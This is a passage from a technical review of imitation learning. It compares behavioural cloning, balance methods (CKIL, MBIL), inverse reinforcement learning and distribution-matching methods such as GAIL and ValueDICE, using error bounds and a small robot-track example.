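Two losses with the same ideal solution can still give different policies when data are scarce, and the one that departs from maximum likelihood may do better. Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.7 in some state, and the log contains five visits to it. Cloning estimates the probability as the fraction of visits on which the expert went left, which is typically off by about 0.20. Adding one imaginary left and one imaginary right to the counts reduces the typical error to about 0.16. With 500 visits, the addition makes almost no difference.

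The best defence of the balance loss against the likelihood argument is that MBIL's density models smooth the targets that the policy learns from. This smoothing could let MBIL beat behavioural cloning on one trajectory, even though the dynamics contain no further evidence about the expert.

But a regulariser helps only if it pulls the policy towards a better one. If the expert goes left with probability 0.9 instead, adding the two imaginary commands raises the typical error from about 0.13 to 0.15. Neither CKIL nor MBIL comes with a proof that its loss pulls towards better policies.

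### How errors compound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard analysis of cloning's weakness in 2010. Suppose a task lasts H steps, with a reward of up to one point per step, and the learner chooses a wrong action with probability epsilon in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from a single mistake and gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so the expected loss is at most about epsilon × H².

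With epsilon at 0.001 and 100 steps, a learner that never recovers loses about 5 points on average. With 200 steps it loses about 19, because it has twice as many chances to make a mistake and loses about twice as many points when it makes one. A learner that lost only one point per mistake would lose 0.1 points on average with 100 steps and 0.2 with 200.

The analysis does not show that cloning suffers this loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that Ross and Bagnell's example concerns one particular policy with error rate epsilon. On that example, cloning matches the expert's score exactly after a single recorded trajectory.

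### What any learner can achieve with discrete actions

Rajaraman and colleagues then asked how well the best possible algorithm could do. They studied problems with a finite number of states, S, and N recorded trajectories of H steps each. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, they found these rates, leaving out constant factors:

| What the learner has | Loss of the best known algorithm | Loss no algorithm can avoid |
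|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | S × H²/N | S × H²/N |
| Freedom to act and query the expert for N episodes | S × H²/N | S × H²/N |
| Recordings and the exact dynamics | S × H^1.5/N | S × H/N |

Cloning achieves the rate in the first row. The lower bound comes from an environment in which every action except the expert's leads to a dead end with no reward. With N recordings, some states will be missing from the log, and any learner has to guess in those states, including a balance method, which has no estimate of the expert's chain there.

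The bound applies to any algorithm, including CKIL and MBIL, but only if the expert may follow a different policy at every time step. In that case, the expert's action in a state at step 5 gives no information about what it would do in the same state at step 6. Balance methods assume a single policy for all steps and pool all the logged data, so the H² result does not establish what they could achieve on the problems they are meant for.

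The last row of the table shows that knowing the dynamics can help. For a 100-step task, H² is 10,000 and H^1.5 is 1,000. The algorithm that achieves the H^1.5 rate, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings into two halves. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half, which leaves many candidate policies that differ only in the remaining states. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state after passing through one of these remaining states. It then picks the candidate whose frequencies, calculated from the known dynamics, are closest to these estimates.

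Maximum likelihood cannot make this choice. Rajaraman and colleagues note that all policies that copy the expert in the recorded states have the same likelihood, even when the dynamics are known. For example, suppose the robot sometimes starts in cell 1 but no recording starts there. Both commands in cell 1 then fit the recordings equally well. A learner that knows the track can calculate that left keeps the robot at the wall, while right takes it towards the dock, where the expert spends most of its time.

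*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) later proved that MIMIC-MD can run efficiently and that no algorithm can improve on its H^1.5 growth. This advantage does not carry over to CKIL or MBIL, whose losses do not involve calculating where the learner would go. Even with the exact transition law, MBIL's loss would still cover only recorded tuples.

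### A better guarantee for cloning

Foster and colleagues studied the case that is closer to the balance methods' assumptions, in which one policy applies at every step. They proved that cloning with the log loss does much better here than the older theory suggested. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − delta, no more than

8 × R × log(2M/delta) / n,

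where R is the largest possible total reward, M is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings. The length of the task does not appear. On the track, there are eight policies that always give the same command in a given cell. With 1,000 recordings and delta at 0.05, the loss is at most about 5 percent of R, whether an episode lasts ten steps or 10,000. If the task pays a point per step, R grows with H, so the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

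Length drops out because, if the learner and the expert start in the same state and their wheels slip at the same moments, they stay in the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether one follows the learner's trajectory or the expert's. A candidate policy that departs from the expert in 1 percent of trajectories has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of agreeing with all 1,000 recordings, so cloning almost certainly rejects it.

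The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidate policies. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that cloning can be unstable in practice and that existing theory is often too coarse to explain why. One possible cause is that the network cannot represent the expert's policy exactly.

They also proved a lower bound that does cover balance methods. Any imitation algorithm has an expected loss at least proportional to H/n on some problem with two states, two actions and a single policy for all steps, even if the algorithm knows the dynamics and can query the expert. So in the worst case, a balance method cannot improve on log-loss cloning's dependence on the horizon or the number of recordings.

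Experts who choose at random are harder to imitate. If a task gives a point per step, the number of recordings that any algorithm needs can grow with H², and log-loss cloning again achieves the best possible rate.

These lower bounds allow a balance method to do better on a particular task, or to reduce the loss by a constant factor. A factor of two would matter to someone with one recording. Balance methods could also get a guarantee from the result of Foster and colleagues, who note that it applies to any algorithm whose distribution over trajectories provably comes close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. CKIL's consistency theorem does not establish this closeness, because it covers only the density estimates.

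### Continuous actions

The guarantee for cloning breaks down when a deterministic expert has continuous actions. If the expert sets a motor to 0.5 and the learner sets it to 0.5001, the Hellinger distance between their choices is at its maximum because they never issue the same command. A useful theory has to account for how far apart the commands are and how the environment responds to small differences.

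Simchowitz and colleagues provide such a theory. Their main result is the exponential growth of errors mentioned earlier under density estimation. For example, a deviation that grows by 5 percent per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The result holds even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies out by itself. The proof constructs two environments, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which environment it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would copy the expert poorly. A learner that copies the expert well on the recorded states makes at least one of the two environments unstable.

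The result covers every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, which Simchowitz and colleagues say includes offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without interaction. They stress that the proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A balance method estimates the dynamics, but from the same expert data, which is not enough to tell the two environments apart.

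The exponential bound applies to policies with a smooth average command and the same noise in every state, but the noise in MBIL's robot policy can vary between states. For a broader class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result: either the error grows exponentially, or it shrinks more slowly with extra data than the error on the expert's states does. MBIL's network is also not perfectly smooth, because its ReLU units produce functions with kinks. The theorems therefore do not strictly cover MBIL, but the balance loss is not designed to exploit these exceptions. Tasks with discrete actions, such as CartPole and Acrobot, fall outside this theory.

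Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid exponential error in stable systems:

- The policy can be non-smooth, so that its commands change abruptly between nearby states.
- It can use noise that depends strongly on the state, as diffusion policies do. These generate a command by gradually removing noise from a random starting point.
- It can commit to several actions at once, which roboticists call action chunking.
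- The recordings can be spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Plain cloning then works well, provided the expert is smooth and corrects disturbances.

They tested some of these on a system built to be difficult. Cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved the diffusion policy further. Sending random commands or none produced larger errors at first, but the errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

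None of these remedies requires the balance equation, and action chunking conflicts with its present form. A policy partway through a chunk takes an action it chose earlier, but the equation assumes that each action depends only on the current state. One could treat a chunk as a single action, but the transition law would then have to predict several steps ahead.

If the system is unstable, these changes to the policy are not enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some unstable systems, errors grow exponentially for every algorithm that learns only from recordings, including all balance methods, whatever kind of policy it uses.

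### EDM and the claim that expert data contain more

EDM, the algorithm that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2020, was an earlier attempt to get more than cloning does from expert recordings alone. It adds a term to the cloning loss:

loss = average of −log pi(a|s) − average of log rho(s),

where both averages are over the expert's data and rho is meant to be the learner's own distribution of visited states. The extra term should reward the learner for visiting the same states as the expert. But calculating rho requires running the policy, so EDM uses a substitute. The policy network gives each action in a state a score, and exponentiating and normalising the scores gives the action probabilities. EDM adds up the exponentiated scores in each state and treats the total as a measure of how often the learner visits that state.

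Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, object that this total need not be related to the states the learner visits, since the transition law does not appear in it. Suppose a state has two actions, both with a score of 0. The learner chooses them equally often, and the total is 2. If both scores rise to 3, the learner still chooses them equally often, but the total is about 40. In EDM's model, the state is now about 20 times as common relative to the others.

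The extra term can also do harm. Swamy and colleagues construct a two-state problem in which a single parameter controls the policy, and the expert's value is 1. At that value the cloning term no longer moves the parameter, but the extra term still pushes it away. EDM can therefore miss the expert's policy even with unlimited recordings, whereas cloning would find it. According to Swamy and colleagues, Jarrett's group responded with a blog post acknowledging a problem with the original paper's notation.

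MBIL does not have this defect. Its transition model is trained on real transitions, and the expert's policy satisfies the balance equation when the densities are exact, so the dynamics term moves the learned policy towards the expert's. CKIL's entropy bonus causes a milder form of the problem unless lambda shrinks as the dataset grows. Agrawal and colleagues cite the critique when they discuss EDM's limitations.

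The critique does not account for EDM's good scores in Jarrett's experiments. The extra term may have acted as a regulariser, and the balance loss might do the same. Jarrett and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a classifier together with this kind of density model makes the classifier's probabilities more reliable.

### Tuned cloning as a competitor

ValueDICE, the distribution matching method used as a baseline for both balance algorithms, once appeared to show that an offline method could clearly beat cloning. It scored much higher in the original experiments on simulated robots with one expert trajectory. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the comparison and found that cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. With even a small amount of weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning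 nearly matched the expert and did as well as ValueDICE.

ValueDICE had its own regulariser and performed poorly when Li and colleagues removed it. They also showed theoretically that, for a simplified version of ValueDICE on problems with finitely many states, the cloning policy is one of the optimal solutions. For a related method that matches occupancy measures directly, it is the only optimal solution when there is one recorded trajectory. Without interaction, the training objective gives no guidance about unvisited states.

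They attribute cloning's success to the benchmark, whose simulated robots are almost deterministic and always start in nearly the same position. A learner that copies the recorded actions accurately therefore stays close to the recorded states, and errors have little chance to compound. For deterministic environments with finitely many states, the known bound on cloning's loss grows with H instead of H². Similarly, in 2024 Foster and colleagues trained log-loss cloning on Walker2d with episodes of different lengths and found that, after they adjusted the rewards for length, the gap between learner and expert did not grow as episodes became longer.

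Earlier papers had found behavioural cloning much weaker partly because they kept only scattered state-action pairs from each trajectory, which removed states that the learner would pass through. Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random transitions and varied starting positions, where a complete recording would no longer be enough to keep the learner near states it was trained on.

Agrawal and colleagues took their squared-error form of cloning from Li and colleagues. The regulariser that failed to stop cloning's decline on two of the robots was orthogonal regularisation, the kind ValueDICE uses. The main text of the MBIL paper does not mention weight decay, which worked for Li and colleagues, so cloning with a well-chosen amount of weight decay is the most important missing baseline. If it matched MBIL, two density models and a balance loss would be a needlessly complex way to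 prevent overfitting.

### What additional data changes

The lower bounds for learning from recordings alone no longer apply when the learner also has data about what happens off the expert's path. In 2021, Chang, Uehara and colleagues, in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, presented a method called MILO that uses such data. It needs a small set of state-action pairs from the expert and a large set of transitions from some other policy, which may be much less skilled. MILO then works as follows:

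1. Train several neural networks on the large dataset to predict the next state.
2. Define a penalty for each state and action that is large where the networks disagree, since disagreement suggests that the data there are thin.
3. Simulate the learner inside the model, and adjust its policy to match the expert's state-action pairs while avoiding the penalty. A cloning term keeps it close to the expert's recorded actions.

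The guarantee for MILO has two parts. The first depends on how accurate the model is in the states and actions the expert uses, and it shrinks as the large dataset grows. The second depends on the number of expert samples and grows linearly with H. Chang and colleagues contrast this with a bound for cloning that grows with H², but 2024 results from Foster and colleagues have narrowed the theoretical gap.

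The large dataset has to cover what the expert does, but not every possible situation. In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues used a million transitions from policies that scored 25 to 66 percent as high as the expert. They gave the learner very few expert pairs, drawn at random from many trajectories, because cloning already does well with one complete trajectory. MILO beat cloning and ValueDICE on all five robots. Cloning on the two datasets combined also failed to match the expert, because it could not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

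They then replaced the large dataset with data from worse policies. The table gives MILO's score as a fraction of the expert's:

| Robot | Original data | Data from a policy about half as good | Data from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

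On HalfCheetah, MILO fell from near-expert performance to almost nothing while the number of expert samples stayed the same. This decline fits the theory, because a poor policy rarely reaches the states an expert visits.

Agrawal and colleagues left MILO out of their comparison because it uses extra data, which the strictly batch setting excludes. Where such data exist, a balance method could fit T̂ to transitions from any policy, because the transition law is the same whoever is acting. P̂ would still need the expert's transitions. Better estimates of T on the expert's path would make the balance loss more accurate, but the loss would still not use the extra data about other states unless the method also simulated the learner inside the model, as MILO does.

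## Doing without an inferred reward

Behavioural cloning and the balance methods learn a policy directly from recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward that explains what the expert did. Agrawal and colleagues argue that imitation should not depend on this extra step. However, a reward has uses that a policy lacks.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn how drivers choose routes. They gave each route a reward equal to a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles on local roads and the number of hard left turns. Drivers don't always take the best route, so the model gives every route a probability proportional to exp(reward). A route whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. They then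 found the weights that make the recorded routes most probable.

The formula suits a road network, where a turn always leads to the same street, but it gives too much weight to unlikely high rewards when actions have random results. Suppose a safe route has a reward of 5, while a shortcut has a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The shortcut's average reward is 0.1, yet the formula predicts that the expert takes it about 60 percent of the time, because 0.01 × e^10 is larger than e^5. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later version that avoids this by averaging over the random results before it compares actions. This version predicts that the expert takes the shortcut less than 1 percent of the time.

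In this version, the expert maximises its total reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices. Three equations give the resulting policy:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma × sum over s' of T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log of the sum over a of exp(Q(s,a))

pi(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and V(s) is the value of the state itself. The algorithm fits the reward weights in a loop:

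1. Start with any weights.
2. Solve the three equations for the policy that is best under the current reward.
3. Calculate how often this policy encounters each feature.
4. Raise the weights of features that the expert encounters more often than the policy does, lower the others, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the only feature on the three-cell track is being at the dock, with a reward of theta per step. When theta is 0, the policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every cell. With gamma at 0.9 and a start in cell 1, its discounted time at the dock is 2.39 steps, compared with 6.71 for the expert. The algorithm therefore raises theta until the two times match, at about 2.1.

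The fitted policy commands right with probability 0.83 in cell 1, 0.97 in cell 2 and 0.88 at the dock, whereas the expert does so with probability 0.9 in every cell. The policy matches the expert's time at the dock but not the expert's Markov chain. This is good enough if the expert cares only about time at the dock. Ziebart and colleagues rely on the result that a learner with the expert's feature counts earns the same reward as the expert if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Matching feature counts is a coarser form of matching occupancy measures.

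### Many rewards for one policy

The data do not determine the reward, even if the expert's policy is known exactly. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The entropy model rules out this case on the track, because with a zero reward it predicts each command half the time, and the expert commands right 90 percent of the time.

It does not rule out potential-based shaping. Choose any number Phi(s) for each state and add gamma × Phi(s') − Phi(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Suppose the original reward is 1 for each step that starts at the dock, and Phi is 0, 5 and 10 in cells 1, 2 and 3:

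| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Cell 2 to dock | 0 | 4 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Stay in cell 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stay at dock | 1 | 0 |
| Dock to cell 2 | 1 | −4.5 |

The original reward is positive when the robot is at the dock, while the shaped reward is positive when it approaches the dock and zero when it stays there. If the robot goes straight to the dock and stays, both give a discounted total of 8.1. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so shaping changes the total for every trajectory from a given start by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

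Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given policy under the entropy model. Rearranging the three equations gives

r(s,a) = log pi(a|s) + V(s) − gamma × sum over s' of T(s'|s,a) V(s').

Any choice of V gives a reward that fits, so the track has three free numbers, one for each cell. If all three are zero, the reward is log pi(a|s), which is −0.11 for right and −2.30 for left, and restates the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also known only up to shaping and changes in places the expert never goes.

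### Three complaints about inferring rewards

In the CKIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues object that reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to errors in the inferred reward. The MBIL paper adds that any extra criterion for choosing among the possible rewards introduces its own errors. But choosing the wrong shaping has no effect on the policy as long as the environment stays the same, and other errors have a limited effect if they are small everywhere. Suppose a task gives up to one point per step, gamma is 0.99, and the inferred reward is never off by more than 0.01. The best policy under the inferred reward then loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 2 points out of a possible 100. The objection is much stronger for states and actions missing from the log, where the error could be any size. Errors in P̂ and T̂ likewise affect the policy in balance methods.

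The second complaint is about the computation needed to solve a planning problem at every update of the reward. Ziebart and colleagues still managed to use a road network with more than 300,000 segments, although they saved time by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. Newer methods avoid the loop. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) infers a reward from fixed data without explicitly optimising a policy, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the loop with the simpler steps in its title. The formula from Cao and colleagues suggests why such shortcuts are possible. Once a classifier has estimated the expert's policy, only V remains to be chosen. The complaint is therefore fair for the original algorithm but no longer for the whole approach, and MBIL also needs computation to train its two density models.

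Agrawal and colleagues also object that a human expert may not be maximising any reward. Taken literally, this cannot be true of an expert who satisfies the balance equation. If the expert's policy gives every action some probability, the reward log pi(a|s) explains it under the entropy model. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others explains the policy.

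The complaint applies more strongly to the restricted rewards that people use in practice. On the track, a reward that depends only on the cell cannot explain an expert who commands right with probability 0.9 everywhere. Under the entropy model, an expert who does so in cells 1 and 3 would have to command right with probability 0.99 in cell 2, where the choice affects both how soon the robot reaches the dock and how far it might fall back. The balance equation doesn't require the probabilities in different cells to be related in this way.

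### Inferring rewards from a fixed dataset

AVRIL, one of the baselines for CKIL and MBIL, comes from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It trains one network for Q and another for a probability distribution over rewards. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts the method to training small language models on the outputs of larger ones, describes its objective as having three parts:

- The policy derived from Q should make the expert's actions probable, as in cloning.
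- The reward distribution should stay close to a prior, which can favour rewards near zero.
- The reward implied by Q, which is Q(s,a) − gamma × Q(s',a'), should be probable under the reward distribution.

If Q is 5 for (2, right) and 6 for (3, right), the implied reward for that step is 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4. Like MBIL, AVRIL therefore adds to cloning a term that links consecutive state-action pairs.

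AVRIL's rewards are less reliable than one might expect from its policies. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that AVRIL's reward distribution tracks the correct one poorly even in a simple grid world. A slight change to the weight of the third part can also make the distribution collapse to near certainty or revert to the prior, and the original AVRIL paper does not explain how to choose that weight.

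*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses a single Q function for both policy and reward. The policy comes from the second and third equations of the entropy model, and the implied reward is Q(s,a) − gamma × V(s'), averaged over next states. Training raises the implied reward on the expert's data while holding down the value of the starting state, and a penalty can keep rewards small.

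Without the penalty, this objective reduces to behavioural cloning when the log contains complete trajectories. The flow constraint makes the average of V(s) − gamma × V(s') over the expert's normalised occupancy measure equal (1 − gamma) times the average value of the starting state. This leaves the average of log pi(a|s), because Q(s,a) − V(s) = log pi(a|s). The dynamics therefore affect the objective only through the penalty. Garg and colleagues similarly recover an earlier form of regularised cloning as a special case.

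With discrete actions, IQ-Learn can compute V(s) exactly as a sum. V(s) is never smaller than Q(s,a) for any action, so Q(s,a) − V(s) cannot rise above zero. With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, so IQ-Learn estimates V from actions chosen by a separate policy network. If that network adapts too slowly to changes in Q, Q can rise at the expert's actions without a matching rise in the estimate of V, and training can appear to improve without limit. This may help explain the exploding Q values that led Agrawal and colleagues to leave IQ-Learn out of their robot experiments. The problem does not affect the classic control tasks, whose actions are discrete.

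### Reward extrapolation error

A learned reward can be badly wrong in situations the data do not cover. Suppose a recorded driver travels at 40 to 60 kilometres per hour, and the inferred reward rises with speed over that range. A simple model may continue the trend and give an even higher reward to 200 kilometres per hour. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this reward extrapolation error in *CLARE*. Reinforcement learning makes it worse by searching for actions that look good, including those that only look good because the estimate is wrong. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a learner with a fixed dataset cannot try such an action to discover the error.

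CLARE uses expert recordings and a larger, more varied dataset that may come from less skilled policies. It trains a dynamics model on all the data, then alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy inside the model under the new reward. Each reward update raises the reward on recorded state-action pairs, with more weight on the trustworthy ones, and lowers it on pairs that the policy generates inside the model. This discourages the policy from leaving the region covered by the data.

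Yue and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learner can fall short of the expert. One of its terms is the model's average error where the learner goes, multiplied by 2 × gamma/(1 − gamma). With gamma at 0.99, the multiplier is 198, so an average error of 0.001 in the transition probabilities adds about 0.2 to the bound. For comparison, the average reward per step can range from −1 to 1.

CLARE's second dataset does not exist in the strictly batch setting. Agrawal and colleagues add that when expert recordings are few or the other data are mostly poor, CLARE may imitate the poor behaviour. Policies learned by balance methods and cloning may also be wrong in unfamiliar states, but these methods have the advantage that their training does not search for actions with overestimated rewards.

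### What a reward offers

A reward can be optimised again when the environment changes. Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of reward weights from trips to many destinations and used it to predict routes for 7,403 other trips. The most likely route under the model shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for the fastest route.

Suppose someone swaps the wires of the robot on the track so that each command moves it the opposite way. A robot rewarded for being at the dock can learn to command left, but a policy fitted to the expert's original chain still commands right and drives away. The rewarded robot needs either practice or a model of the new dynamics to adapt. It must also have inferred a suitable reward, because the reward log pi(a|s) fits the recordings perfectly but still favours commanding right once the wires are swapped.

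Observing an expert in more than one environment can reduce this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, if the expert has the same reward in both. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the dynamics in which to observe the expert, and one version plans them all in advance. Both approaches need more than recordings from a single environment.

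A reward can also help a learner do better than a flawed expert. If the expert's commands to go left are mistakes, a robot that maximises its time at the dock would avoid them by always commanding right. Its discounted time there would be 7.71 steps, 15 percent more than the expert's 6.71. Exact chain matching would reproduce the mistakes. The MBIL paper leaves flawed demonstrations to future work.

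However, the entropy model treats mistakes as random, so if a taxi driver always avoids a fast bridge because of an outdated belief about traffic, the algorithm may infer that the driver dislikes bridges. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead combines evidence from several demonstrators without assuming that any of them is optimal. The user has to decide how far from optimal each demonstrator may be, and a larger limit leaves more rewards possible.

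People can also inspect a reward. Ziebart and colleagues converted their weights into seconds of driving time and found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes with many short roads. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as asking why the expert acts, rather than how. But the answer is only as reliable as the assumptions used to narrow down the reward. Someone reading the shaped reward for the track could conclude that the robot has no reason to stay at the dock.

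## Matching transition laws and matching occupancy distributions

Distribution matching trains a policy to visit each state-action pair about as often as the expert does over whole trajectories. Balance methods instead compare the learner with the expert one step at a time. A perfect match on either measure implies a match on the other, but when the learner is imperfect, a small error at each step can produce a large difference in visit frequencies.

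### From inverse reinforcement learning to GAIL

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from the entropy model of inverse reinforcement learning, written with a cost c(s,a) in place of a reward. They proved that inferring the cost and then finding the best policy for it amounts to solving a single problem:

choose pi to minimise psi*(rho_pi − rho_D) − H(pi),

where H(pi) is the policy's discounted entropy, and

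psi*(rho_pi − rho_D) = maximum over c of [sum over s and a of c(s,a) × (rho_pi(s,a) − rho_D(s,a)) − psi(c)].

The sum is the learner's cost minus the expert's, and psi is a penalty that discourages extreme cost functions. On the three-cell track, a robot that commands left and right at random spends 2.39 discounted steps at the dock, while the expert spends 6.71. A cost of −1 per step at the dock gives a gap of 4.32, and a cost of −1,000 gives a gap of 4,320. Without a penalty, scaling the cost can make the gap arbitrarily large, so the solution must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

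Exact matching is impractical with a finite log. Most state-action pairs never appear in it, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that turns psi* into the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Up to a constant, this divergence equals the best score that a classifier D can achieve:

maximum over D of [average of log D(s,a) over the learner's pairs + average of log(1 − D(s,a)) over the expert's pairs].

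D(s,a) is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the learner. For the random robot, the best classifier gives a probability of 0.94 to (1, left) and 0.17 to (3, right). GAIL uses log D as the cost, which is −0.06 for the first pair and −1.80 for the second, so training pushes the robot towards the dock. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
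2. Adjust the classifier to separate these trajectories from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with log D as the cost.

Each improvement to the policy changes its occupancy measure, so the classifier needs new samples. Li and colleagues put the requirement at about three million interactions on simulated robots. Ho and Ermon needed about as many interactions as it took to train the experts from the true reward.

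In return, GAIL needs few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks with about 50 state-action pairs from each expert trajectory. On the simulated robots it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 percent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. Li and colleagues later showed that using incomplete trajectories had put cloning at a disadvantage. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still uses the objective as a starting point for imitation with several agents.

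### How ValueDICE avoids fresh data

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), removes the need for new samples by rewriting the objective. It minimises the KL divergence from the expert's occupancy measure to the learner's, with both scaled to sum to 1. A standard identity expresses the negative of this divergence as

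minimum over x of [log(average of exp(x(s,a)) over the expert's pairs) − average of x(s,a) over the learner's pairs].

The second average is the obstacle, because it requires data from the learner. ValueDICE replaces x with a difference between successive values of another function, nu:

x(s,a) = nu(s,a) − gamma × average of nu(s',a'),

where s' comes from the environment and a' from the learner's policy. This change of variables comes from *DualDICE* (2019), a method for estimating how one policy's visits differ from those in a dataset. Along a trajectory, almost everything in the discounted sum of x cancels:

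(nu_0 − gamma × nu_1) + gamma × (nu_1 − gamma × nu_2) + ... = nu_0.

The average over the learner's pairs therefore becomes (1 − gamma) times the average of nu(s0,a0). To calculate it, ValueDICE needs only recorded starting states and the actions the learner would choose there. The complete problem is

maximise over pi, minimise over nu: log(average of exp(nu(s,a) − gamma × average of nu(s',a')) over the expert's pairs) − (1 − gamma) × average of nu(s0,a0).

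For a given policy, the best nu is the discounted sum of future values of log(rho_pi/rho_D). It is high for actions that lead to states the learner visits more often than the expert. Training the policy to lower nu therefore takes the place of a separate reinforcement learning algorithm and needs no explicit reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues also gave a version that adds transitions from the learner's own attempts, so that the policy gets guidance when it is off the expert's path. To show why recovery matters, they used a ring of states where the expert's data covered only states 0, 1 and 2. ValueDICE learned to head back towards states 1 and 2 from anywhere on the ring. A learner cannot tell from the expert data alone what the actions do in the other states, so it needs another source of information to find the way back.

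### The biased gradient and two repairs

Neural networks normally train on small random batches of data. This works well when the loss is an average, because the batch gradients match the full gradient on average. ValueDICE's loss contains the logarithm of an average, which small batches underestimate on average. Suppose exp(x) is 1 for half the expert's pairs and 9 for the other half. The true logarithm is log 5, or 1.61, but the average logarithm is 1.10 with batches of one pair and 1.35 with batches of two. The gradients are biased in a similar way. Larger batches reduce the bias, but using more batches does not remove it.

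A second bias arises when the same action can lead to different next states, because the average over next states is inside an exponential. For example, if nu(s,a) is 1, gamma is close to 1 and the next value is either 0 or 2 with equal probability, the correct exponential is about exp(1 − 1) = 1. Estimating it from one sampled next state at a time gives about 1.54 on average. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) notes that this restricts unbiased estimates to deterministic environments, and proposes an alternative that allows random transitions. Kostrikov and colleagues found the biased gradients good enough on their benchmarks, but those simulators are almost deterministic, so they barely tested this second bias.

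*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) replaced the KL divergence with the earth-mover distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. This distance can be written as the largest difference between the average of a function f over the expert's pairs and its average over the learner's pairs, where f may not change too quickly. This formula has no logarithm or exponential, so using a single sampled successor causes no bias. SoftDICE also rewards random choices in the expert's states, and it can train without data from the learner.

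Sun and colleagues also criticised the version of ValueDICE that mixes the learner's past data into both distributions, saying it no longer guarantees recovery of the expert's policy. This is too strong when the distributions are exact, because if the same data makes up a fixed tenth of each mixture, the mixtures are equal only when the remaining parts are equal. But their objection applies when the match is imperfect, because a small difference between the mixtures can correspond to a larger one between the learner and the expert.

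*ODICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem in this family, known as DICE methods. These methods compare a value V(s) with gamma × V(s'), and training adjusts both. A network's gradients at neighbouring states are often similar, so the two adjustments can cancel. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of V is (1, 0) at s and (0.9, 0.4) at s'. With gamma at 0.99, the combined direction is about (−0.11, 0.40), so the adjustment for s' cancels 89 percent of the one for s. ODICE removes the part of the gradient at s' that lies along the gradient at s, which gives a combined direction of (−1, 0.40) if the rest keeps its full weight.

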